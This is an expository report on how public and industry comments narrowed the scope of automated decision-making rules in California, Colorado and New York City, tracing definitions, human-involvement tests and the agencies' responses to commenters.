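# How Industry Comment Shaped the Scope of Automated Decision-Making Rules

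## Automated decision rules and how the public comments on them

Automated decision rules are laws and regulations on software that makes or informs decisions about individual people, such as whom to hire, lend to, or accept as a tenant. Between 2022 and 2026, agencies in California, New York City and Colorado wrote such rules, and each had to define which software it meant. Much of the software on the market produces a score or ranking for a person, who then decides. A rule covers those products if it applies to software that "facilitates" or "assists" a decision, but it leaves most of them out if it applies only to software that "replaces" the human decision-maker. Because the choice of verb can determine whether a rule covers most commercial systems, commenters fought hard over that verb and similar ones. Agencies often, but not always, revised their drafts in the direction businesses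 asked for.

### What the rules require

California and Colorado both regulate "automated decision-making technology", or ADMT, and in both states the duties begin on January 1, 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two. A California firm must notify people before it uses ADMT to make a "significant decision" about them. The notice must cover the kinds of personal information that affect the output, the human's role, and what happens to people who opt out. People have a right to opt out, except from some hiring and admissions tools, but a firm doesn't have to offer this if it lets them appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Anyone who asks can also learn how the system processed their information, what output it produced and how the firm used it.

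Colorado requires less before the decision, only a prominent public notice, and more after it. When the decision goes against someone, the firm must explain it to that person. The August 2026 draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require the explanation to be specific. In one of the draft's examples, a landlord charges a deposit of two months' rent instead of one because software gave the tenant a risk score of 82 out of 100. The landlord would have to disclose the score and the data used to produce it. The tenant could then have wrong data corrected, though not the score itself. Colorado's law also provides for review by a trained person with authority to override the decision.

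New York City's Local Law 144 covers only software used in hiring and promotion, which it calls automated employment decision tools (AEDTs). Its main requirement is that employers not use an AEDT unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year.

### The four parts of scope

These duties apply only to systems that fall within all four parts of the rule's scope.

California's definition of automated decision-making technology covers technology that processes personal information and uses computation, but excludes a list of ordinary tools. The National Law Review lists web hosting, caching and data storage among them. Businesses wanted these exclusions to be unconditional, but the agency refused. A listed tool loses its exemption if a firm uses it to replace human decision-making. Colorado excludes tools that people use solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft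 or route information for human review.

Human involvement is the part a person plays in a decision that also uses the software's output. Most disputes over scope are about how much human involvement should take a system outside the rule.

California's and Colorado's rules both cover decisions about lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment and health care. Colorado, which calls these "consequential decisions", also includes insurance and essential government services. Its rules cover some decisions on price and terms, while California's apply only to decisions to provide or deny a service.

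California and Colorado also differ in which organizations they cover. Zweifel-Keegan notes that California's rules apply to a company only if it has roughly $28 million in annual revenue, handles the personal information of 100,000 or more consumers or households a year, or earns over half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado has no size threshold and includes nonprofits.

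A rule with a broad definition can still regulate little if its duties apply to only some of what it defines. Several commenters told the California Privacy Protection Agency that its definition of automated decision-making technology (ADMT) was too broad because it did not mention significant decisions. The agency replied in *FSOR Appendix B* (FSOR means final statement of reasons) that adding the phrase would be redundant because the duties already applied only to ADMT that makes significant decisions.

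### How much human involvement takes a system out

Suppose a bank's software scores each loan applicant. A loan officer reads and understands the score and the rest of the file, and is free to approve or refuse the loan. The table lists the main tests from broadest to narrowest, with the likely result of each for this bank.

| The rule applies if the software's output… | Where the test comes from | The bank's scoring software |
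|---|---|---|
| makes, guides or assists a decision | Colorado's statute, as the starting point of its definition | In |
| has more than a trifling, trivial or incidental effect | Colorado's proposed Standard 1 | In |
| substantially assists or facilitates a decision | New York City's statute; California's November 2024 draft | Probably in |
| is a substantial factor in the decision | Colorado's proposed Standard 2 | Depends on how much more the rest of the file counted |
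| outweighs every other criterion, or overrules other conclusions | New York City's final rules | Out, unless the score counts most |
| produces a decision without human involvement | California's final rules | Out |
| is the whole decision, with no person taking part | Some business comments in California | Out |

The order of the middle rows is open to argument, since "substantially" has no fixed size. The ends of the range are clearer.

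Colorado's law covers ADMT when it "materially influences" a consequential decision, which means that its output affects the outcome and is more than a "de minimis" (negligible) factor. In its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the Colorado Department of Law offered two readings of "de minimis" and asked the public to choose. Under Standard 1, a factor is not negligible just because other factors counted for more. Under Standard 2, it may be negligible if other information independent of the software "played a significantly larger role". Whether the same statutory words cover the bank's software could therefore depend on which standard the department chooses. The department adopted Standard 2 in its October interim draft, according to Crenshaw's (2026) *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, filed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce.

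California's final test is narrow, but it still covers some decisions that a person nominally reviews. Under the definition quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), a business "substantially replaces" human decision-making when it uses the output to decide "without human involvement". Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyzes it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A clerk who clicks "approve" on every recommendation does not reliably meet any of these conditions, so the system stays in scope. This makes California's test broader than a rule for solely automated decisions. How much broader it is in practice will depend on enforcement, because an outsider can seldom see how carefully a reviewer reads. Some commenters told the agency that employers had already used token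 human involvement to escape New York City's law. The agency replied that a business "cannot self-certify out of coverage".

### From statute to final rule

Agencies write these definitions through notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which they publish a draft, take comments from anyone, and then adopt a final text. Yackee (2019), in *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States*, traces the federal version to the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 and notes that every state now has its own administrative procedure act. California's privacy agency took its ADMT rules through every stage, and its timeline, *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, gives the dates.

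An agency can regulate only where a statute gives it power. In November 2020, California voters approved a privacy law that created the California Privacy Protection Agency. According to the agency's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024), the law directed it to write regulations on 22 topics, including people's rights of access and opt-out where businesses use ADMT. The law largely left the agency to decide what counted as ADMT.

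In the pre-rulemaking stage that followed, the agency invited preliminary comments in February and March 2023 and held three public sessions on early drafts in May 2024. According to a chart by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the agency must publicly consult the parties that its rules would bind. This informal stage lasted 21 months, twice as long as the formal one. It is also the hardest to study, because any change a business wins before the formal proposal is already in the first official draft and will not show up when later drafts are compared. In Colorado the informal stage closed on July 13, 2026, the date of CCIA's *Automated Decision-Making Technology Rulemaking* (2026), a letter from the technology trade association to the attorney general. The formal proposal came out 29 days later. The department acknowledged that many early comments had urged it to clarify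 "materially influence", and it responded with the two standards.

California's privacy agency began the formal process on November 22, 2024, when it published its notice, the draft text and a 123-page initial statement of reasons. According to the California Office of Administrative Law's *Why do agencies adopt regulations?*, an agency has one year from that point to finish and must take written comments for at least 45 days. The privacy agency extended the comment period and added a hearing on February 19, 2025.

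An agency that changes the meaning of a proposed rule must reopen it for public comment. According to a flowchart from the California Cemetery and Funeral Bureau, which follows the same state procedure as the privacy agency, a substantial change that is sufficiently related to the original proposal needs a 15-day comment period, while a major change needs a new 45-day notice. On May 9, 2025, the privacy agency released revised text that made the biggest change to the rule's scope, from "substantially facilitate" to "substantially replace". It used the 15-day procedure but allowed 24 days for comment.

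The agency's board adopted the final text on July 24, 2025. The last step was legal review by the Office of Administrative Law, a separate state body that checks each regulation against six standards: authority, reference, consistency, clarity, nonduplication and necessity. The office received the rules on August 8 and approved them on September 22 (California Office of Administrative Law, *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action*, 2025).

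Colorado is trying to complete the same process in under eight months. The governor signed the statute on May 14, 2026, the formal comment period ran from August 11 to October 26 with an interim draft in between, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

### What an agency must answer

No agency has to do what commenters want. Yackee writes that federal law gives the public the right to participate in rulemaking "but not the right to influence" it. Federal agencies must still respond to significant comments, as the Supreme Court restated in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). California's procedure extends that duty to all comments. According to CDII's *The Rulemaking Process* (2024), a set of state training slides, the agency must either describe how it changed the proposal to accommodate each comment or explain why it rejected the comment. The agency includes these replies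 in its final statement of reasons. The privacy agency's replies on its revised text alone fill 141 pages.

Agencies also write those pages for readers other than the commenters. The California Office of Administrative Law's *OAL Review for Compliance with the Six Substantive Standards* (2023) describes what happens when someone challenges a regulation. A regulation is void if it alters a statute or enlarges its scope, and substantial evidence in the rulemaking record must show that it is necessary. Courts decide for themselves what a statute means, but the weight they give an agency's reading depends partly on the "thoroughness evident in its consideration" and the validity of its reasoning. An agency is therefore safer in court if it has answered an objection fully in writing than if it ignored it.

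According to the same guide, the reviewing office normally presumes that an agency has authority for a rule if it cites a law that permits the rule. Once a public comment challenges that authority, the presumption is no longer conclusive. A commenter can therefore raise the legal risk of a broad definition without persuading the agency, which may be one reason so many business comments in California were about the limits of the statute. One commenter argued that the agency could regulate only fully automated systems. The agency replied that the statute refers to businesses' use of ADMT and is not limited to "solely" automated decisions.

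The record is imperfect evidence of an agency's motives, because the agency's replies to comments give the reasons it is prepared to defend, which may differ from the reasons it acted on.

### Capture and correction

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry acts to steer its regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. All three elements are required, so a rule is not captured if it merely happens to suit business, or if businesses lobbied to change it but the public lost nothing by the change.

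The second case is common, because firms know their own products and spot drafting errors that an agency has missed. California's revised text of May 2025 said that ADMT "includes profiling", meaning the automated evaluation of a person's traits or behavior. Business commenters pointed out that a reader could take this to cover all profiling, even where no decision followed from it. The agency added a phrase limiting the clause to profiling that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The duties had never applied to other profiling, so the fix removed an ambiguity with little or no loss to consumers. The agency did not open a third comment period, which a substantive change would have required.

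The change from "facilitate" to "replace" is much harder to classify. It removed a whole class of systems from the rule. The agency defended this by arguing that ADMT is riskier when no human is involved. Critics answered that people tend to defer to a machine's output, a habit known as automation bias, so a human reviewer offers less protection than the agency assumes. Whether the narrower rule focuses the burden on higher-risk uses or benefits industry at the public's expense depends partly on how reviewers behave, which can't be determined by counting which commenters got the changes they wanted.

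### Four checks on whether a comment caused a change

Whether a change amounts to capture depends first on whether comment caused it. Four checks help determine this, and the profiling clause is a convenient example to test them on.

The objection came in during the May 2025 comment period, and the new phrase appeared afterward in the final text. The comment had to come first to have caused the change, but that order alone proves little, since busy rulemakings attract requests for almost every possible change.

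Similar wording in a comment and a rule is some evidence that the comment influenced the rule, and the evidence is stronger when the words are unusual. One comment proposed "profiling that replaces or substantially replaces human decisionmaking", and the agency's phrase is nearly identical. The words "without human involvement" in California's definition would be weak evidence even if a business had asked for exactly those words. A supporter of the revised text observed that other states and the federal government use similar thresholds, so an agency and a commenter could both have taken their wording from the same sources.

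The agency responded to the comment on profiling by writing that it disagreed, that the regulations were already clear and that no further clarification was necessary. It still made the change the comment requested. Where the reply and the edit conflict, the edit is better evidence of what the comment achieved.

The third check is whether other pressure was present. Governors, legislatures and courts can all influence an agency, and federal agencies also answer to a White House office that reviews their drafts. If one of these wanted the same change as business did, the first two checks will overstate the influence of comments. The California agency mentioned the governor in three of its answers on the wider definition of ADMT, but not in its answer on profiling. Comments are therefore a safer explanation for the small edit on profiling than for the large edit to the definition.

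## California's privacy rules: how the text narrowed from draft to draft

The privacy law that California voters approved in 2020 told the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) to regulate ADMT but did not define it. The CPPA's *Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2023) reproduces the instruction, which covers access and opt-out rights, mentions "profiling", and requires businesses to answer access requests with "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely outcome for the person.

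The instruction leaves open how much the software must contribute before a decision counts as automated, and which decisions matter. Its mention of profiling gives some support to a broad definition, since profiling often comes before a decision that a person makes, but the phrase "automated decisionmaking" suggests a narrower one, in which the software itself decides.

### The definition of ADMT

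Every version of the definition begins with technology that processes personal information and uses computation, but the versions differ in what else the technology must do. The last column of the table uses the earlier example of the bank whose loan officer reads a software score along with the rest of an applicant's file.

| Version | The technology uses computation to… | The bank's scoring software |
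|---|---|---|
| December 2023, discussion draft | "make or execute a decision or facilitate human decisionmaking" | In |
| March 2024, discussion draft | "execute a decision, replace human decisionmaking, or substantially facilitate human decisionmaking" | In if the score is a key factor |
| November 2024, formal proposal | The same as March 2024 | In if the score is a key factor |
| May 2025, revision adopted that July | "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking" | Out |

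The December 2023 definition, which the board had previewed that summer, set no minimum for how much the software had to contribute to a decision. It covered any "system, software, or process" that made up all or part of a decision-making system, so even a spreadsheet that sorted applicants by income would have qualified. IAPP's *CPPA's draft automated decision-making rules unpacked* compared it to the broadest category in Colorado's older privacy regulations, not its 2026 ADMT law.

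The CPPA first narrowed the definition in its March 2024 *Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*. It changed "facilitate" to "substantially facilitate", which meant using the output "as a key factor in a human's decisionmaking". The draft's example was a score that a reviewer uses as "a primary factor" in a significant decision. A decision can have several key factors, but "primary" suggests one that ranks at or near the top. If a bank treated the score as one of five important considerations, it could have argued that the rules didn't apply, while a regulator could have argued that they did.

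The March draft also added the list of exempt tools, including spreadsheets. As a warning against evasion, it gave the example of a business that would be using ADMT because it uses spreadsheet formulas to decide which employees to fire.

The CPPA's *Proposed Text (CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations)* (2024), the formal proposal of November 22, 2024, kept the March definition and changed only the spreadsheet example. In the new version, a business uses ADMT when it runs a regression on its best managers' personal information to find their common traits, then looks for those traits in junior staff to decide whom to promote. A manager who uses a spreadsheet to combine scores that colleagues have given each employee is not using ADMT, because the spreadsheet only organizes human evaluations. Apart from this example, the first narrowing was complete before the formal comment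 period began.

The second narrowing came late in the process and took five weeks. The agency had extended the comment period to February 19, 2025, because of the Los Angeles wildfires, and staff brought a revised text to the board on April 4. The CPPA's *Explanation of Modified Text of Proposed Regulations* (2025) lists only two changes to the article on ADMT, a compliance date and a clarification of what a business must tell its contractors when someone opts out. According to an article on Mondaq, a legal news site, the agency had seemed ready to go ahead with far-reaching rules. Instead, the board told staff to narrow the definitions of ADMT and significant decision and to drop behavioral advertising. By May 1, revised definitions headed the list of ADMT changes in the CPPA's *Potential Modifications to Proposed Regulations* (2025), a set of slides for the board. The agency published the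 new text on May 9.

The new text changed "substantially facilitate" to "substantially replace". It also dropped both spreadsheet examples and the phrase "execute a decision", which the CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* calls duplicative. The agency said it made the changes in response to public comments, for consistency with other jurisdictions, and to focus on higher-risk uses "at this time".

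This edit replaced the "key factor" test, which depended on how much the software's output counted, with one that depends on what the person did. A bank's score could be the most important factor in every loan decision and still be out of scope if an officer properly reviews each file.

The agency's examples show the difference. In the November proposal, a typical output was a compatibility score "which a human may use as a key factor to make a hiring decision". That use is now out of scope if the human's review is genuine. In another example, a business used emotion-assessment technology in job interviews to determine whom to hire. In the final version, the business videotapes the interviews and the software decides whom to hire "without human involvement".

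### The three-part test for human involvement

Because "substantially replace" means making a decision without human involvement, the definition of human involvement now determines much of the rules' reach. The definition, as Faegre Drinker quotes it, requires a reviewer to understand the output, analyze it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. If any condition is not met, the decision counts as having no human involvement. Suppose a chain of shops buys software that scores job applicants from 0 to 100, and a store manager makes each hire. The first condition fails if nobody has told the manager what the score predicts. The second fails if the manager looks at the score and ignores the résumé. The third fails if company policy forbids hiring anyone who scores below 60.

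Some of these conditions are easier to check than others. Written policies show who has authority to change a decision, and training records give some evidence of whether reviewers understand the score, but neither shows whether a manager analyzed a particular application. The test sets no minimum review time per file and doesn't require reviewers to reject any share of the software's recommendations, so a manager who follows every one might still satisfy it.

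Screening software is harder to classify. Suppose the chain's software rejects 950 of 1,000 applicants and a recruiter carefully reviews the other 50. Under the wording of the test, the software is ADMT for the 950 because no human was involved in rejecting them. Many employers use software at this stage, so the final definition may cover more hiring software than the phrase "without human involvement" suggests.

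The agency made a related cut that is harder to justify. Businesses must analyze privacy risks in writing before certain kinds of processing, and the proposal's section on these risk assessments listed possible safeguards. One was to evaluate whether the ADMT needed human involvement. The CPPA deleted it, reasoning that ADMT no longer includes uses with human involvement. But the systems still in scope are those that operate without a qualified reviewer, and asking whether to add one seems most useful for them.

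### Which decisions count as significant

The December 2023 draft used the phrase "decision that produces legal or similarly significant effects" and listed eight fields: financial or lending services, housing, insurance, education, criminal justice, employment or independent contracting, healthcare, and essential goods or services. The March 2024 draft shortened the phrase to "significant decision", kept all eight fields, and added examples, such as bail bonds under criminal justice, and groceries, medicine and fuel under essential goods. The November proposal also made no cuts.

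In May 2025 the agency removed insurance, criminal justice, and essential goods and services, leaving five fields. It said this would simplify implementation for businesses. Removing insurance may matter less than it appears, because the state's privacy act already excluded some insurance data. The same rulemaking added an example of how information subject to the Insurance Code falls outside that act.

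The agency also removed "access to" from the earlier drafts' wording, which had covered decisions that result in "access to, or the provision or denial of" a service. The final rules cover only provision or denial. The agency did not say which cases it meant to exclude. One possibility is software that moves a patient to the back of a clinic's queue, which affects access to care without denying it. The earlier wording probably covered such software, but the final wording may not.

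Several smaller edits narrowed the definition further:

- The lists of education and employment decisions used to begin with "includes" and now begin with "means". A business can no longer be in scope for a similar decision that the lists leave out.
- Allocating or assigning work now counts only for employees. The proposal's first example of a significant decision was a rideshare company that used ADMT to allocate rides and set drivers' fares and bonuses. If the drivers are independent contractors, the allocation of rides is now out of scope, though their pay is not. The CPPA deleted the example as duplicative.
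- A decision to provide or deny housing doesn't count if it depends only on whether the housing is vacant and whether payment has arrived.
- Advertising to a consumer is never a significant decision.

The agency also added definitions of financial services, housing and healthcare services, terms that commenters had asked it to clarify. It based the definitions on existing state and federal laws. The definition of financial services expressly includes check cashing and money transfers, so a firm in those businesses can't argue that the term means only banking.

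### Profiling, advertising and training

In the early drafts, a business could owe people notice, access and an opt-out even if it made no significant decision about them. The CPPA's *Automated Decisionmaking Technology* (2023), a slide deck for the board's December 8 meeting, lists two such uses: profiling workers, job applicants and students, and profiling people in publicly accessible places. It also lists three more as options for the board: profiling for behavioral advertising, profiling children under 16, and using personal information to train ADMT.

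The list of uses that would trigger the duties grew before it shrank, and it grew while the agency was narrowing the definition of ADMT. By the formal proposal, behavioral advertising and training had moved from options into the text, and the definition of profiling had expanded to include predictions about a person's intelligence, aptitude and mental health. But the separate option on children was gone, and profiling at work or in public counted only if it involved "systematic observation", meaning methodical and regular or continuous observation.

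The May 2025 revision removed all of these triggers from the ADMT rules, leaving significant decisions as the only trigger. The risk assessment rules kept some of the removed triggers in reduced form.

| Use in the November 2024 proposal | Final ADMT duties | Final risk-assessment duty |
|---|---|---|
| Profiling workers, applicants and students through systematic observation | Dropped | Kept for automated processing that draws inferences about them |
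| Profiling people in publicly accessible places | Dropped | Narrowed to inferences from a person's presence in a sensitive location, such as a healthcare facility or place of worship |
| Profiling for behavioral advertising | Dropped | Dropped |
| Training ADMT that could make significant decisions or identify people | Dropped | Kept if the business intends such a use |
| Training systems that could generate deepfakes | Dropped | Dropped |
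| Training AI that could operate generative models | Never applied | Dropped |

The sharpest reversal was on behavioral advertising. The proposal let businesses refuse an opt-out in some circumstances, but never for behavioral advertising or training. The final ADMT rules include no right to opt out of behavioral advertising. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted that the proposal would have covered targeted advertising based on first-party data, which a company collects from its own customers. California's separate right to opt out of the sale or sharing of personal information remains, but it does not apply to a company that uses only its own data.

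Because of that distinction, the agency kept its example of a budgeting app that shows users advertisements for payday loans on other websites. The proposal required the app's owner to carry out a risk assessment both because it profiled users and because it shared their information. In the final rules, only the sharing triggers the duty. The agency deleted an example about a grocery chain that tracks shoppers' phones over Wi-Fi, since an ordinary shop is not a sensitive location.

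The important change for training replaced "capable of being used" with an intent standard. A general-purpose model has many possible uses, so the first wording could have required a risk assessment from almost any developer that trained one on personal information, whatever it planned to do with the model. The final wording requires an assessment only if the developer intends one of the listed uses. The final rules still give the example of a company that trains facial-recognition technology on faceprints from consumers' photographs.

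### The deleted definition of artificial intelligence

The March and November 2024 drafts defined artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The definition expressly included large language models. In May 2025 the agency deleted the definition and every use of the term in the regulations.

Removing AI from the definition of automated decision-making technology (ADMT) did not exempt it from the rules. When a commenter asked the California Privacy Protection Agency to put it back, the agency replied that the rules already apply when a business uses ADMT for a significant decision, "including when the ADMT leverages AI". An amendment to the privacy act that took effect on January 1, 2025 also recognizes that personal information can exist in the form of an AI system capable of outputting it.

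The deletion mainly affected companies that build AI for others. The proposal would have required a business that supplied ADMT or AI to another business, for any activity requiring a risk assessment, to provide all the facts the customer needed for its own assessment. The final rules require this only of a business that supplies ADMT for significant decisions, and only for facts available to it. A developer whose customers all keep a qualified reviewer in the process does not have this duty, because its product is not ADMT when used that way.

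### The opt-out and the lost security exception

One change in May 2025 appears to have gone against businesses. It removed a proposed exception that would have let a business refuse an opt-out if it needed the ADMT for security, fraud prevention or physical safety and used it solely for that purpose. A similar exception had been in the text since December 2023. The final rules do not include it.

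The narrower scope explains most of this change. The exception had covered significant decisions, the profiling of workers and students, and profiling in public places. It was most obviously useful to businesses that profile people, such as a shop that uses facial recognition to protect its staff or an employer that monitors accounts for intruders. These businesses no longer need it because profiling alone no longer triggers the right to opt out.

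The removal does affect fully automated significant decisions, though. Suppose a lender's software rejects loan applications that it flags as fraudulent, and nobody reviews the rejections. Under the proposal, the lender could have refused opt-outs on fraud-prevention grounds. Under the final rules, it must offer an opt-out or let applicants appeal to a person who can overturn the decision, unless a qualified employee reviews each application first, which would take the software out of scope.

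The agency widened a related protection for confidential information. In the proposal, only a business relying on the security exception could withhold details that would compromise its security, fraud-prevention or safety work when it issued notices or answered access requests. The final rules let any business withhold certain information of this kind, as well as trade secrets.

The other exceptions had already become easier to use before the formal proposal. The December 2023 draft let a business refuse an opt-out if it needed ADMT to provide a service a person had requested, but only if it had no reasonable alternative. The business had to show that an alternative would be futile, would be less valid, reliable and fair, or would impose extreme hardship. The draft's example of hardship was a business with 20 employees and $25 million in annual revenue that would have to spend millions or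 hire 50 people. By November 2024 the agency had replaced this exception with the human appeal, which any business can choose to offer, and with exceptions for hiring, admissions, work assignment and pay. To use the latter, a business had to evaluate whether its software worked as intended and did not discriminate.

### Lighter duties and lower costs

The May revision also reduced what businesses must do for systems that remained in scope. The agency deleted a section that would have required any business using facial, voice or emotion analysis for significant decisions or extensive profiling to evaluate whether the technology worked and whether it discriminated. It also deleted a requirement to give an extra notice to people who received certain adverse decisions. The proposal would have prohibited processing if the risks to privacy outweighed the benefits, but the final rules only state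 that prohibiting such processing is the goal of a risk assessment.

A few disclosure duties became more specific. In the notice it gives before using ADMT, a business must now explain how it would make the decision about someone who opts out.

Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025) reported the agency's estimate that the revision would save California businesses about $2.25 billion in the first year, or 64% of the previous draft's cost. That implies a fall from roughly $3.5 billion to $1.3 billion. The total includes savings from changes to other rules, such as those on cybersecurity audits. For the ADMT rules alone, the estimated saving was 83%. The board's chair, Jennifer Urban, described the revised text as "cut to the bone".

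The 83% figure gives a sense of the revision's size, but it is not the share of systems removed from the rules. It combines businesses' savings from software that fell out of scope with their savings from lighter duties on software still in scope.

### Adoption and after

The second comment period ran from May 9 to June 2, 2025, and drew hundreds of comments, according to IAPP's *CPPA Board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules*. The agency decided to make no further substantive changes, and the board adopted the rules on July 24. The CPPA listed the words it added to limit the profiling clause as "non-substantial changes", alongside corrections to commas and cross-references.

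During the revision the agency also set the compliance date, January 1, 2027, to give businesses more time.

In its final statement of reasons, the agency says it may revisit the definitions of both ADMT and significant decisions in future rulemakings to strengthen privacy protections. When the board adopted the rules, board member Alastair Mactaggart gave a different reason for revisiting them. "Nothing is written in stone", he said, and the board could come back to anything that turned out "not to be workable".

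## California's privacy rules: who asked for the changes and what moved the agency

The agency released its narrower text less than three months after the first formal comment period closed on February 19, 2025. Business groups had asked for most of the cuts. But the governor, a group of state legislators and a member of the agency's board had asked for much the same cuts, so the overlap between business comments and the final rules doesn't by itself show that the comments caused the change.

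### What businesses asked for

The California Chamber of Commerce, whose members account for about a quarter of the state's private-sector jobs, made many of these requests in one letter, *CCPA Rulemaking* (2025). The table compares its main requests on ADMT with the May 2025 text.

| What CalChamber wanted | Did the agency do it? |
|---|---|
| Limit the opt-out to significant decisions made "without human involvement" | Yes, with a three-part test of what counts as involvement |
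| Limit it further, to decisions that pose a significant risk to privacy | No |
| Remove every reference to artificial intelligence | Yes |
| Remove behavioral advertising | Yes |
| Remove the duties on training ADMT | In part: the opt-out went, but some risk assessments stayed |
| Remove the extra notice after an adverse decision | Yes |
| Remove the notice before a business uses ADMT | No, but a business may combine it with its existing privacy notice |
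| Limit "essential goods and services" to emergencies | The agency went further and deleted the category |

CalChamber read the statute as creating no separate right to opt out of ADMT. It argued that the agency could only explain how existing rights, to opt out of the sale or sharing of personal data and to limit some uses of sensitive data, apply when a business uses ADMT. The agency rejected this reading. Under it, a person turned down for a job by software might have had no opt-out unless the software used sensitive data.

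CalChamber argued that voters had already decided which advertising people could opt out of. The 2020 ballot measure let people opt out of advertising based on their activity across different businesses, while the proposal would have extended the opt-out to a grocery store's pet-food discounts for customers who regularly buy pet food. Technology and advertising trade groups made the same argument, and Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech, Advertisers Fight California Privacy Rule Proposal* (2025) reported that the proposal would upend the advertising models of companies such as Google and Meta.

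CCIA, the technology trade association, wanted businesses to have to assess the risks of profiling only if they will base a significant decision on the profile, not whenever they could. The agency adopted similar logic in its intent standard for training, but it did not adopt CCIA's proposal for profiling. Employers that profile their workers through systematic observation must still assess the risks, even if no significant decision follows.

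Some business letters came too late to have caused the May revision. In its June 2 *Comments on Revised Proposed Regulations* (2025), the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce and Workday, thanked the agency for the new definition and for deleting references to artificial intelligence. It also welcomed the removal of "access to" from the definition of significant decisions, because those words "can inadvertently capture a wide range of non-significant actions". The agency did not give this reason for the edit, but the alliance's explanation helps show what software companies thought they had gained.

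The Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Submits Comments to the California Privacy Protection Agency on Proposed Rulemaking* recommended clarifying "substantially facilitate" to give businesses more certainty and focus the rules on the highest-risk uses. The agency replaced that test, although it had the milder option of keeping it and defining it better, for example by saying how much weight makes a score a "key factor".

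### The argument from European law

CalChamber argued that a decision isn't automated if a person can overturn it. Another commenter on the business side made a similar argument based on European law in a letter dated February 19, 2025. The commenter wrote that "automated decisionmaking" is a term of art from European privacy law, now found in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and means a decision made by software alone. The commenter argued that California's voters adopted this meaning when they approved a law using the term, so the agency could regulate technology that replaces human decision-making, but not technology that "executes" a decision someone has already made or "substantially facilitates" a person's decision.

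To illustrate executing a decision, the commenter described a law firm that pays a bonus to associates who work more than a set number of hours. A program that identifies who qualifies only applies the firm's decision. The commenter added that the official 2020 ballot materials never mentioned automated decision-making, so voters were unlikely to have authorized broad rules on it.

The May text followed this letter closely. The agency removed "executing" and "substantially facilitating," as the commenter had asked, and deleted the spreadsheet regression example the commenter had objected to. But it rejected the legal theory, replying to a later comment that the statute is not limited to "solely" automated decisions.

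The theory has some support in Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. California's statute also borrows from the GDPR, since both require "meaningful information about the logic involved".

But Article 22 uses the word "solely" to exclude decisions that people help make, and California's statute omits that word. If "automated decision-making" already meant decisions made without people, "solely" would be unnecessary. Elsewhere in the letter, the commenter noted that the GDPR refers to decisions with "significant" effects while California's ADMT provision does not, and concluded that voters had chosen to leave that idea out. By the same reasoning, voters also chose to leave out "solely".

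The Court of Justice of the European Union has also read Article 22 more broadly than the commenter did. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, sells lenders scores that predict whether a person will repay. A person who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and said that the lenders made the decisions. On December 7, 2023, the court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The court reasoned that otherwise the credit bureau would escape Article 22 because it didn't make the final decision, and the lender usually couldn't explain a score that another company had calculated.

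"Draws strongly" is much closer to the "key factor" test that California abandoned than to "without human involvement". But it is uncertain how far the judgment extends, because the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. The concern about a gap in protection is also weaker when a bank calculates its own scores, since it can explain them. The judgment came three years after California's vote, so it can't show what voters understood in 2020.

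Other European material supports the agency's claim that its final definition matches practice elsewhere. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities finalized in 2018, Article 22 still covers a decision that gets only token human review. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. California's three-part test is very similar. Colorado's older privacy regulations also let a firm refuse an opt-out if a person meaningfully considers the data and can change the outcome.

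European law therefore made the narrower definition defensible but didn't require it. The agency could have cited SCHUFA as a respectable precedent for keeping a test based on how much the software's output counts.

### What consumer and labor groups wanted

Consumer groups at first supported the proposal and asked the agency to strengthen it. In February, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) and the Consumer Federation of America commended the draft and recommended six improvements, including a stronger definition of ADMT. Gedye, Higginbotham and colleagues (2025), writing for the nonprofit Consumer Reports, also wanted a better definition. Three months later, after the agency had cut parts of the proposal, Consumer Reports said in Gedye, Schwartz and Brookman's *Comments of Consumer Reports* (2025) that the revised definition left many Californians unprotected, and it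 listed provisions to restore.

Their main objection was that a business could escape the rules by adding a human reviewer in name only, which may cost less than giving notices, handling opt-outs and answering access requests. Three comments in the California Privacy Protection Agency's table of responses explain why such a reviewer is likely to defer to the software. Businesses often use the software in new areas where few people have the expertise to check it, and reviewers may have too many cases to examine each one. The commenters said that product design, openness about how a system decides and limits on workload can reduce the problem, but that the rules required none of these.

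The same comments proposed a stricter test, under which a reviewer would need "sufficient authority, resources, and time" and would have to consider a thorough description of the system's logic from its developer. The agency refused to change the text, answering that the duty to analyze the output already "includes devoting the necessary time and resources". That reply could help an investigator dealing with an employer who gives reviewers ten seconds per application, but the protection would be stronger in the regulation itself, where employers are more likely to see it.

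Other commenters wanted the rules to cover systems on which human users "heavily rely", but the agency refused this request too. This test resembles SCHUFA's, and it would have covered many of the cases that worried consumer groups without covering every spreadsheet. A regulator would have found it hard to prove how much a reviewer relied on a score. The final test has a similar weakness, because a regulator must find out whether the reviewer really analyzed the score.

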